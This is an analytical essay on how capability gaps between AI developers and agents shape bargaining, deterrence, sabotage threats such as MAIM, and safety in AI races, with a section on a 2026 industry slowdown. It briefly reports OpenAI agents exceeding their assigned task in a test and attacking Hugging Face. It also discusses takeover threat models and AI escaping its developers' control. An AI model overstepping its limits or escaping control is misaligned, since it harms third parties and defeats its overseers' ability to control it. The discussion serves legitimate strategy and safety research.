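Availability is whether someone can use an agent at all, which takes agent software as well as a good model. Quality covers the agent's intelligence, speed, reliability, access to tools and disposition. Including disposition fits Liang and Xu's results, since an agent can be highly capable but too soft a seller. Quantity is the number of agents someone can run. A retailer with a thousand agents could ask a thousand suppliers for offers at once and play them off against each other, even if each agent was mediocre.

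These advantages compound when the same actor has both more agents and better ones. Sharp and colleagues think agents could create deeper divides than earlier technologies did, because they act on their owners' behalf and compete with each other directly. A wealthy person's agent might win them a better medical appointment or legal settlement. Agents could also reduce inequality. Many people fail to claim benefits because the forms are difficult, and an agent that filled them in for free would help poor people most.

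Sharp and colleagues raise the idea of entitling every citizen to a baseline level of help from AI agents. They call this "universal basic agency", by analogy with universal basic income. A government could run a public agent or subsidise private ones, and the law could require each agent to act only in its user's interest. The researchers warn that choosing one company to supply everyone might strengthen that company's hold on the market.

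A baseline public AI agent would help most with ordinary work. If it can fill in a benefits form correctly, it can still do so after rich people buy better agents. In a contest, however, it becomes less useful whenever opponents upgrade theirs. To protect tenants in disputes with large landlords, a government would have to keep improving the public agent as the landlords' agents improved, which would cost far more than providing a fixed minimum.

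An agent is also of little use if other companies refuse to deal with it. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) report that online platforms can block agents almost at will, even when a customer has authorised them. Amazon, for example, has sued the AI company Perplexity over such access. Pattison and colleagues propose that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to send an agent instead, and that platforms should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms. Without such a rule, a shop could use a strong agent to set its terms and turn away any customer's agent that might challenge them.

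Another possible remedy is to match agents by capability, like weight classes in boxing, using credentials that let them deal with others of similar strength. But a customer with a weak agent often needs something from a company with a strong one, and matching would either prevent the sale or make the company use a weaker agent. The credentials would also have to measure the abilities that matter in the deal. Qwen3-Max would qualify for the top class in Liang and Xu's negotiations and still do badly there as a seller.

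Governments could instead cap the power of agents. Sharp and colleagues object that a cap might hold back innovation, and that developers might pull out of small countries with burdensome rules, leaving people there with no agents at all. Making the transaction less of a contest may often be easier. A single posted price for everyone leaves nothing to haggle over, although the price may not be low. Where bargaining continues, a simple program could check a deal against the owner's limit before the agent accepts it. Such a check would have stopped most of the worst mistakes in these experiments.

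### From a stronger model to a superhuman one

None of these experiments involved a superhuman negotiator, and it would be a mistake to extend their results in a straight line. In simple bargaining, there may be little left for a superhuman system to gain. Liang and Xu compare some of their results with the economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, in which two sides take turns to make offers and know everything relevant about each other. The side that makes the first offer gets this share of the surplus:

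(1 − *d*2) / (1 − *d*1 × *d*2)

Here *d*1 and *d*2 are the fractions of the deal's value that the first and second sides keep after each round of delay. If both keep 90 per cent, the first side gets about 53 per cent. Intelligence doesn't appear in the formula because the model assumes that both sides reason correctly. If a human-level agent can work out its share and insists on it, even a far cleverer opponent gains nothing by holding out.

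Real negotiations give a stronger agent more ways to win. A superhuman agent might work out its opponent's limit from small hints in the wording of messages, line up other suppliers before the talks begin, or draft a contract whose consequences the weaker agent can't foresee. A program can easily check whether a payment exceeds a budget, but it can't check a 400-page contract if nobody on the weaker side understands what its clauses will cost in five years. The loss could be much larger than a few dollars on a bicycle, and even harder to notice.

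Current models may also bargain less aggressively than future ones. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and agents that calculate their best move from probabilities. The calculating agents pressed hard for surplus and often rejected offers, while the language models negotiated conservatively and accepted most offers. Liang and Xu similarly found that language models gave an impatient buyer 40 per cent of the surplus, compared with about 13 per cent in theory. A superhuman agent trained to win might be less generous, though its developer could also train it to be fair.

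The effect of a large gap also depends on the contest. Under the chess rating formula, a player rated 800 points below an opponent can expect to score only about 1 per cent of the available points. A lawsuit leaves less room for skill if the facts are clear and the judge is competent. In share trading, the weaker side can often refuse to trade. If A's system offers B a share at what looks like a good price, B has reason to suspect that A expects the price to fall.

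B might still choose to deal with a superhuman partner because the deal could be worth more. B would get $200 from half of a $400 deal with an equal, but $300 from 30 per cent of a $1,000 deal with a much stronger partner. In the negotiations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, however, mixing strong and weak agents did not significantly increase the total value.

C can avoid some of these problems by renting A's system for its disputes with other firms. This works less well when C negotiates with A, for example over next year's rental fee, because A controls the agent that would represent C. C then needs someone else's system, and B's may be the best available.

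## Can weaker actors still check the strongest?

A customer who dislikes A's terms can often refuse the deal, but not if A can impose them by force, sabotage or threats to cut off supply. B and C then need some way to resist, and how hard that is depends on how far ahead A is.

### How large a lead is decisive?

The case for racing to build AGI often assumes that AI above some threshold lets its owner dominate anyone with a weaker system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question this assumption in *Against racing to AGI*. They number the levels of AI capability from 1 upwards. An actor with very advanced AI could plausibly overpower actors that have only today's systems, but an actor at level 30 might be unable to overpower one at level 29. It might only be able to overpower rivals as far back as level 15.

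If weaker actors can still check the strongest, then the power of the strongest actor, A, depends on the AI capability of its rival, B, as well as its own. At capability level 30, A might dominate B if B is at level 15 but have to negotiate if B is at level 28.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also give reasons to expect rivals to stay fairly close. Extra compute and data bring diminishing returns, so advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it. Followers can also steal the leader's model. AI companies are generally placed at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, and only level 5 withstands the best-resourced state operations. If a state stole A's model and had the chips and skills to run it, its AI could jump from level 15 to level 30 at once. Neither reason is conclusive, because better algorithms might make each further step easier, and AI might help A protect its model.

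Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a lead of a few months could still be decisive. In an essay for AI Impacts, he assumed that AI would bring nothing more sudden than another Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times faster than the original. He estimated that a lead of about 30 years would have been decisive in the original, because he thought that on several occasions in the last three centuries the strongest country could have beaten the whole world of 30 years earlier. He guessed, for example, that the Germany of 1939 would have had a 90 per cent chance against the world of 1910.

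At 10 to 100 times the speed, those 30 years shrink to between about four months and three years. By this conversion, China's current lag of six or seven months would be decisive if progress ran at about 55 times its industrial pace. Kokotajlo, who says he is no historian, gave at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project would gain a decisive advantage in such a world.

He later found a mistake in the argument. He had confused a lead in time with a lead in ideas that nobody else has. Suppose the world discovers 100 ideas a year, so that a leader three years ahead has 300 secret ones. If everyone becomes ten times as productive, the others need less than four months to find 300 ideas. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000. It could manage this if it made most of its discoveries itself and kept them secret, but probably not if it got 90 per cent of its ideas from published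 work, because its rivals would get those ideas too.

Kokotajlo still thought that faster progress shortens the lead an actor needs, and that a single company might gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30 per cent of the relevant research at the start.

An intelligence explosion could bring this about, since the leader's own AI would then do most of the research. In Gan's model, the capability gap grows twelvefold even though the follower stays exactly six months behind. B could therefore lose its ability to check A without falling further behind in time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that A has a decisive advantage only as long as it controls its AI, and that very fast progress makes losing control more likely. This gives A a reason to slow down, but B and C would be no safer if A's AI escaped.

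### Nuclear weapons

If B has nuclear weapons, they are probably its best protection, because they work even if B's AI is far worse than A's. To defeat them, a superhuman system would have to find and destroy nearly all of them at once, cut the links between B's leaders and their forces, or shoot down whatever B launched.

To eliminate B's nuclear deterrent, A would have to destroy almost every warhead. Suppose B has 300 warheads and A has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average three would survive, and the chance that none would survive is only about 5 per cent. A's odds would be better if one discovery, such as a way to track submarines, exposed many warheads at once.

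Experts disagree about whether AI could do this. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report fears that it might find submarines and mobile launchers, or make a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, thinks that countermeasures could thwart such efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Rendall and his co-authors suspect that people may be no better able to judge this than gorillas are to work out how humans might defeat them. That may be true of a system far beyond human level, but A would still have to build its sensors and interceptors, and B might notice before they were ready.

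A deterrent can also become dangerous while it still works. If B merely suspects that A can find its weapons, B has a reason to launch at the first ambiguous warning. A weaker state that is falling further behind might automate the decision to launch, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system.

Nuclear weapons also protect B against only some kinds of pressure. B can credibly threaten to use them if A tries to conquer it, but the threat is hardly credible if A raises its prices or disrupts B's banks for a week. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that swarms of small autonomous weapons could do great damage without obviously crossing a nuclear red line. C has no nuclear weapons, so it needs an ally that would risk nuclear war on its behalf. If B is a company, it has only whatever protection its government offers.

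### Supplies and coalitions

B and C might refuse to sell A something it needs, such as chip-making machines. To defeat the embargo, A's superhuman system would have to design a substitute and get it built, or make A's existing chips do so much more that A could wait. Designing the substitute might take days, but building the factory could take years, so suppliers keep their leverage as long as construction is slow.

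An embargo takes time to hurt A, because A keeps the chips it already has, so it would do little if A were a few months from a decisive advantage. Being indispensable can also make a supplier a target. Rendall and colleagues note that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and they expect an AI race to make a war over the island more likely.

Resistance in general, like an embargo, works best when everyone who can help joins. The alliance against Germany, Italy and Japan in the Second World War was one such broad coalition, and it won. Kokotajlo guessed that in 1941 the rest of the world combined was about 300 points stronger than those three on a scale like chess's Elo ratings. By the standard formula, that lead would give a coalition of nearly everyone else an 85 per cent chance of winning, so even a coalition that broad could have lost.

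Kokotajlo argues that a coalition of followers would find it harder to pool AI research than to enforce an embargo, because AI progress depends on a few gifted people talking in person, while an embargo only requires companies not to sell. Combining five human-level systems also would not produce a superhuman one. The members could instead pool their compute to train a better model, but they would have to agree on where to put it and who controls it.

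A could try to break up the coalition, so its system might not have to outperform all the members combined. A could offer C cheap access to its best model in return for leaving, and C might accept if it expected the others to resist A anyway. If enough members reasoned this way, nobody would be left to resist. A coalition that formed before A had much to offer would be harder to split, but its members would also see less need for it at that stage.

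### Quantity against quality

B may have only human-level AI but a lot of it, or it may have more weapons than A. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe as holding that AI is unlikely to bring quick military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Slow progress in robotics would then keep A from quickly turning clever designs into an army.

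A classic model of combat, Lanchester's square law, shows how much numbers can matter. It assumes that every unit on one side can fire at every unit on the other, and it measures a force's strength as

effectiveness of each unit × (number of units)²

If B has 10,000 drones and A has 1,000, each of A's drones must be 100 times as effective as one of B's for the two forces to be equal. B's tenfold advantage in numbers is squared because a larger force both does more damage and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

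The formula fails if the weaker side can't hit the stronger one at all, as in Kokotajlo's historical examples. He claims that a single warship of a new type could defeat a whole fleet of the old type, and that fighter planes 30 years ahead of their opponents would be limited only by how much ammunition they could carry. B's numbers therefore help only if its weapons can still harm A's.

Much the same applies to AI workers. A million human-level systems could watch every part of B's power grid and investigate each odd signal, which no human staff could do. To get past them, A's system would have to use a method they could not recognise, act faster than they could respond, disable the computers they run on, or trick them. Current AI systems can be manipulated, and if B's million workers are copies of one model, a trick that fools one copy will probably fool them all. Running several different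 models would reduce this danger, even if some were slightly less capable.

### When defence is cheaper than attack

A weaker actor does not have to match a stronger one if protecting something takes far fewer resources than attacking it. In cybersecurity, whether defense has this advantage depends on how much both sides invest. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider an attacker and a defender who both search the same software for flaws. If each finds only one, they are probably different flaws, and the attack succeeds. The defender is likely to stop the attack only once it has found and fixed nearly all the flaws.

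Suppose B's software has 100 flaws. If A and B each find one at random, there is only a 1 per cent chance that B has fixed the one A found. If B finds and fixes all 100, A can't get in however much it spends. More investment by both sides can therefore eventually help the defender, as long as its AI is good enough to find and fix every flaw.

Unequal capability can take this advantage away. If A's superhuman system can recognise all 100 flaws and B's human-level system can recognise only 95, A has five ways in, and B can't close them by running more copies. B would have to borrow a better system for the search, write simpler software in which flaws are easier to find, or disconnect anything it could not do without. A follower can check its own code as ordinary peacetime work, and AISI's argument for preparing while open-weight models lag behind relies on the same idea.

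Many writers recommend developing the kinds of AI that help defenders most. Rendall and colleagues say more research is needed on how to do this and whether it would work against a superintelligence. A defence also has to cover everything that matters. If B's computers are secure, A might instead bribe or persuade the people who run them.

### Threatening to sabotage the leader

If B could stop A from finishing its system, B would not need to withstand that system. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which whoever attacks first is also destroyed. Under MAIM, rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI. They could start with covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort,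 bomb the data centres. If every major power expects this, none has much to gain from making such a bid.

The proposal allows competition short of dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to strengthen their economies and armed forces with AI, and to keep dangerous systems away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Under MAIM, A could therefore stay ahead of B, but not so far ahead that B felt its survival was threatened.

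In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the premise that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. If that is right, threats of sabotage will come whether or not anyone plans for them, and governments can only try to make the situation more stable.

MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. A nuclear power promises to retaliate after an attack, which is hard to miss. Under MAIM, B has to act before A has done anything to it, based on a guess about what A's project will become. Because AI progress is gradual and partly secret, A and B may disagree about whether A has crossed the line.

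The threat also works only while A's project is vulnerable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a state-backed project could have strong physical security and vast numbers of AI workers fixing its software. Cyberattacks have rarely done severe and well-aimed damage, even in wars between capable states. If hacking and covert sabotage stopped working, B would have only missiles left. B might fire on a data centre, wrongly believing that A was training its most advanced system there, and start a nuclear war.

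The arrangement also works only if every government involved believes in it. A will hold back only if it expects B to strike otherwise, and it will expect a strike only if it thinks B sees A's project as a mortal danger. A leader who dismisses the danger as science fiction could set off a crisis unintentionally.

Even a successful threat would probably only delay progress. While the largest projects were paused, researchers would keep improving algorithms and chips until a state could pass the old frontier with smaller computers spread over many sites. B would then have no obvious target. The delay might help with safety research and with negotiating an agreement. But rivals in a long stand-off have reason to build AI that seeks power over the other side, and such AI might be harder to control.

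Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject MAIM, because an unrestrained race would also increase the risk of nuclear war and they can't tell which is more dangerous. They think sabotage most deserves consideration if there is strong evidence that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage or that an AI catastrophe is near.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would act early against a rival developing superintelligence. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and politicians are likely to dismiss it as fiction. The two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over research that looks harmless.

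But in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States risked nuclear war over a shift in the balance of power. Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. This creates a problem for MAIM. B could sabotage A's project most easily while it was small and poorly protected, but B's threat would then be hard to believe. By the time the threat was credible, A might have secured its data centres.

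The three dangers in the paper's title include war and the possibility that the country that starts a race may lose it. Rendall and colleagues criticise Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to build a strong lead, use some of it for safety work and then negotiate from strength. The plan assumes that China would not attack while it was falling behind, and that afterwards either China would accept American terms or the United States could disarm it with tolerable losses. These are the assumptions that nuclear weapons and sabotage would affect most.

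The last danger is that humans lose control of the AI altogether. Most of the checks on A would then fail, because they work by giving A's leaders a reason to hold back. An embargo or the loss of a city might not deter an AI that no longer obeyed those leaders. Sabotage could still work if B acted before the AI had spread copies of itself elsewhere.

Miscalculation could lead to a war that nobody planned. Governments can't measure AI capability as easily as they can count missiles and planes, and the tests for it are often poor. Two governments could therefore both enter a war expecting to win. Hackers might also control part of one side's military network without that side knowing.

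Neither superpower currently behaves as if a decisive advantage were close. Rendall and colleagues see little public evidence that China is racing to superintelligence, and the United States has at times loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Both governments might start racing if each became convinced that the other was doing so.

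### When would the leader attack?

If B and C survive for now, their continued independence depends partly on whether A ever decides that attacking them is worth it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this choice in their work on what they call the polarity problem, although their actors are power-seeking AIs, not states or companies.

In the simplest model, the follower survives only if its defence is ready before the leader's attack. If the attack takes nine months to prepare and the follower is six months behind, the follower has three months to prepare its defence.

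The length of the takeoff has no effect in this model because both sides go through it, so it cancels out. That contradicts Bostrom, who thought a takeoff that speeds up near the end would favour the leader. The disagreement arises because the model assumes that a defence ready in time always works, however capable the attacker has become. If success depended on the difference in capability instead, the shape of the takeoff would matter.

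To use the model, one needs only a rough idea of which times are longest. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who expects the lag to last months, while attacks and defences take days:

| Order, from longest to shortest | Probability | Single winner? |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Yes |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Yes |
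| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |

The probability of a single winner is at least 0.92. The leader wins whenever the attack takes less time than the lag or less time than the defence. These probabilities are only illustrative, and someone who expected attacks to take much longer than defences would get a far lower figure.

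In a more realistic version, the leader can choose not to attack. It compares the value of a victory (*V*), of a failed attack (*F*) and of leaving its rival alone (*N*). With *p* for the leader's confidence that an attack would succeed, attacking is worthwhile if

*p* > (*N* − *F*) / (*V* − *F*)

Suppose the leader values victory at 100 and peaceful coexistence at 60.

| Value of a failed attack | Confidence needed to attack |
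|---|---|
| 50 (mild sanctions) | 20% |
| 0 (lasting hostility) | 60% |
| −500 (nuclear retaliation) | 93% |

A leader 92 per cent sure of success would attack in the first two cases and hold back in the third. B and C can therefore deter an attack that would probably succeed, as long as failure would be terrible for A. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that the leader will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

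The number of rivals also matters, because the leader has to defeat all of them to end up alone. If it has an independent 92 per cent chance against each of ten rivals, its chance of beating all ten is 43 per cent. In practice the chances probably aren't independent, since a method that defeats one rival's defences may well defeat the others'. If all ten used the same security software, for example, the leader's chance of beating them all would be close to 92 per cent.

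Uncertainty about who is ahead also discourages attacks in the model. An AI that may unknowingly be behind could suffer a devastating attack while preparing its own, so it has more reason to defend itself. Laboratories that keep their best AIs secret may create this uncertainty.

This seems to conflict with Rendall and colleagues' warning that uncertainty leads to war, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume the AIs cannot bargain. Rivals that can bargain are more likely to reach a deal if they know each other's strength. If no deal would hold, the leader mainly learns from this knowledge that it can safely attack.

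They say a deal might not hold because each side can gain by lying about its strength, and because the follower has no reason to concede if the leader would still benefit from attacking later. But large gains from trade could make peace worth keeping. Rendall and colleagues add that advanced AI might help states make binding promises, which would remove much of the problem.

The simple model also has only one round, so a defence that is ready in time protects B for good. If the inequality lasted, A would keep improving and B's defences would be tested repeatedly. If each new generation of A's system had a 5 per cent chance of breaking them, B would have only a 36 per cent chance of surviving 20 generations. B would be much safer if its defence, like a well-hidden submarine, stayed hard to beat as A's AI improved.

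### Can a decisive advantage go unused?

The lead in AI may change hands. If A could take over this year but knows that B will be able to do so next year, A has a strong reason to use its advantage first. This is an argument against expecting both to hold back. In the model, A's fear of what B will do later lowers the value of leaving B alone. If a successful attack is worth 100 to A and a failed one is worth 0, lowering the expected value of coexistence from 60 to 10 means that A needs only 10 per cent confidence of success to attack, instead of 60 per cent.

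The United States let its nuclear monopoly lapse, although many Americans expected the Soviet Union to build its own bomb. This shows that a leader can let a large military lead go. But the Soviet bomb led to a stand-off and did not give Moscow the power to take over the world, so the example doesn't show that a leader would give up its lead if it expected its rival to dominate it afterwards.

A could also use its advantage without conquering anyone. It could insist on a treaty that stops every country, including itself, from gaining such an advantage again, or it could share its technology until the others had nearly caught up. Rivals that discovered a secret project in time might force A to turn it into a joint one. Power would remain divided in all these cases.

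An unequal world without such an agreement can last only if no lead becomes decisive. B and C would have to keep their deterrents, suppliers and defences effective for as long as A's AI kept improving, and remain confident that they could. If B came to believe that its protection would fail next year, it might attack A while it still could. Rendall and colleagues note that states have gone to war before to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

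## Does an uneven race make developers take more risks?

A developer that fears being overtaken can attack its rivals, or it can try to finish sooner by spending less time on safety, for example by testing a new model less thoroughly. If it then loses control of the AI, its more careful rivals suffer too. The temptation to cut safety work depends on how far apart the competitors are.

### A race in which safety costs speed

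*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. Here *e* stands for enmity, or how much a team minds losing. A team with an *e* of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an *e* of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

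Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the next team by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ. Winning would then be worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, while losing is worth *s* × (1 − *e*). The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as *s* is at most Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses

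*s* = Δ / *e*

or full safety if Δ is larger than *e*. The formula gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Gap (Δ) | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (narrow) | 80% | 90% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 60% |
| 1 (wide) | 0% | 0% |

The follower never wins in this version of the model, but the leader gives up more safety when the follower is closer behind, so an uneven race is safer than an even one.

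If full precautions would delay a project by a year, a gap of 0.1 is a lead of about five weeks and a gap of 0.4 is a lead of nearly five months. At an enmity of 1, the leader uses its whole lead to take precautions and finishes just before a completely reckless follower could. At an enmity of 0.5, it can spend twice that time on precautions, because the follower would rather lose than take the risks needed to win.

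### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk before anyone knows how large the gap will be. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. A high *μ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners. With *μ* at 2 and enmity at 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
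|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, partly because the two best teams are likely to be closer in capability. An exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

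In the model, the race is safest when developers know no one's capability, including their own. A leader that learns its rival is close behind cuts its precautions, but one that learns its rival is far behind can take every precaution. Knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own when enmity is low and skill matters little.

### The incentive to move first

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies a later decision, whether to deploy a possibly unsafe AGI before a rival does. Let *V* be the value of the prize, *π* the probability that the AI is safe, *D* the cost of a catastrophe to each side and *I* the cost of deployment. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

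leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The catastrophe harms both sides equally, so it doesn't affect whether a developer does better by leading or following. Leading is better whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, a catastrophe costs each developer 1,000 and the AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. The leader's expected payoff is −130 and the follower's is −200. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would gain 70 by leading instead of following. If a catastrophe cost 10,000, the advantage of leading would still be 70. Tan calls the conditions under which developers deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region".

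The incentive grows if each side trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. If a developer thinks that its own AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 60 per cent, following is now worth −400 to it. The advantage of leading rises from 70 to 270. The extra 200 is what Tan calls the saviour premium:

*D* × (*π* of one's own AI − *π* of the rival's)

The premium grows with *D*, so the more a developer with this belief fears a catastrophe, the more reason it has to hurry. Two rivals can both hold this belief, but at most one can be right.

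A commenter under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) gave the 80 and 60 per cent figures as rough guesses to explain Anthropic's position. With those odds, it makes sense for Anthropic to ask every laboratory to slow down but to refuse to stop alone.

Tan's comparison assumes that if one side waits, the other deploys at once. If the rival needs another year, the leader can use the time to make its AI safer. Tan accepts this and expects the leader to become cautious again if reliable monitoring shows that the rival is far from ready. Near the end of the race, monitoring could be dangerous, because a follower that sees the leader about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system.

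The result also depends on the loser getting almost nothing. In the example with equal trust, the advantage of leading falls from 70 to 30 if the follower keeps a quarter of the prize, and disappears if the two developers split it equally. A follower that can keep its customers and defend itself therefore has less reason to rush. But sharing the prize does not remove the saviour premium, because with odds of 80 and 60 per cent, leading is still better by 200 under an equal split.

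*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses similar payoffs for a frontrunner and a laggard. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, and a country that races has a safety level of 0.85 instead of 1. If this means an 85 per cent chance of avoiding a disaster worth 0, the expected payoff from racing is at most 0.85. Neither country would then gain by breaking a joint pause if *W* were below 0.15. The larger *W* is, the harder the pause is to sustain.

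### The slowdown of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and tied pausing to having a significant lead. Pressure to slow down grew in the summer, after OpenAI's agents went beyond their assigned task in a test and attacked Hugging Face. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the industry in mid-August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. The companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

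In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted outside evaluators to work permanently inside each company, companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and governments eventually to coordinate worldwide. He hoped to gain a year or two for safety research, but insisted that China must not overtake the United States and its allies.

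OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to slow down, but the US and Chinese governments did not. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins" and that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the long, expensive first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says that no incident caused the delay and that the company wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

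UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued smaller experiments during the delay, while dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work. A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders proposed limiting how far AI may surpass humans and raising that limit as safety methods improve.

Outsiders cannot confirm that Anthropic changed its plans. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date. The blog's author still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because the company mentioned the delay in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

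### Which events fit the models?

Anthropic's February policy matches what both models predict. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, and in Tan's model, the leader can wait only while its rival is far from ready.

The six-week delay can fit the race model, even though the American companies were so close together. In that model, a leader that still has precautions to take can delay by at least the length of its lead. If Anthropic was three months ahead, it could have delayed for longer than six weeks. Its earlier decision to hold back Mythos fits even better, because the model predicts that a leader will use its lead to delay. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that withholding Mythos from February to June had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

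The model does not predict that two nearly equal companies would slow down at about the same time, because with a gap close to zero, neither should give up any speed. Yet the commenter under StanislavKrym's post says that safety problems had forced OpenAI to slow down by about as much that autumn. Perhaps the American companies were less worried about each other than about China, whose models Amodei estimates are up to 6 to 12 months behind. The commenter suspects that the American companies became more willing to slow down because new defences against distillation had made Chinese companies fall further behind. That would support the model, but the commenter is guessing at the companies' motives.

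Tan's model fits less well. Tan predicts that a limited disaster will not decisively slow the race and that voluntary pauses will fail, because neither changes what the winner gains. The attack on Hugging Face was such a disaster, and calls for restraint and some delays followed. But the delays were short and both governments refused to slow down, so the prediction may still prove right. The model also describes the last stage of a race in which the loser gets almost nothing. In 2026, no company was about to deploy a system that would win such a race, and trailing companies were still winning customers.

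Both models explain why developers asked for laws. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, but a rule that slows everyone doesn't change who is ahead. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a longer Chinese version of the same article, reports that Amodei wants companies to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. Anthropic has imposed only a 14-day wait on itself. OpenAI also wants common rules, because careful companies would otherwise lose to reckless ones. The companies may not be able to agree privately to slow down, since competition law could treat the agreement as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal.

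A promise to slow down is also hard to keep if companies can hide their best models. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), cheating becomes more attractive the longer a company's public products lag behind its internal progress, because the cheater can build a bigger lead before rivals respond. Permanent outside evaluators could help by reporting what a company does before it releases anything.

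Developers may also have slowed down for reasons that neither model includes. UA.News quotes Semafor editor Reed Albergotti, who thinks a slower race suits the labs financially because each new AI model costs much more than the last. Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post wonders whether Anthropic had finished one round of pre-training and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway.

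It is unclear how much the saviour premium influences Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei denying that the company is rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Amodei says Anthropic wants to set an example that competitors will copy. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence, which makes others race too, and that it could set the same example from second place. Amodei's condition that China must not overtake the United States is closer to Tan's reasoning, because it makes restraint depend on who would otherwise win.

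### What a leader does with its lead

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader uses its lead to be safer because winning by a year brings no more benefit than winning by a day. A real leader can charge more the further ahead it is, and it might use its lead to seek a decisive advantage instead. A secure lead therefore leads to more caution only if the leader chooses to use it that way.

American developers have some room to slow down without losing their lead over China. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American ones closely. An American slowdown would give them less to follow, so the lead would shrink by less than the length of the slowdown. Even if American developers stopped completely, they would stay ahead for some time, since catching up takes a year in Gan's calibration.

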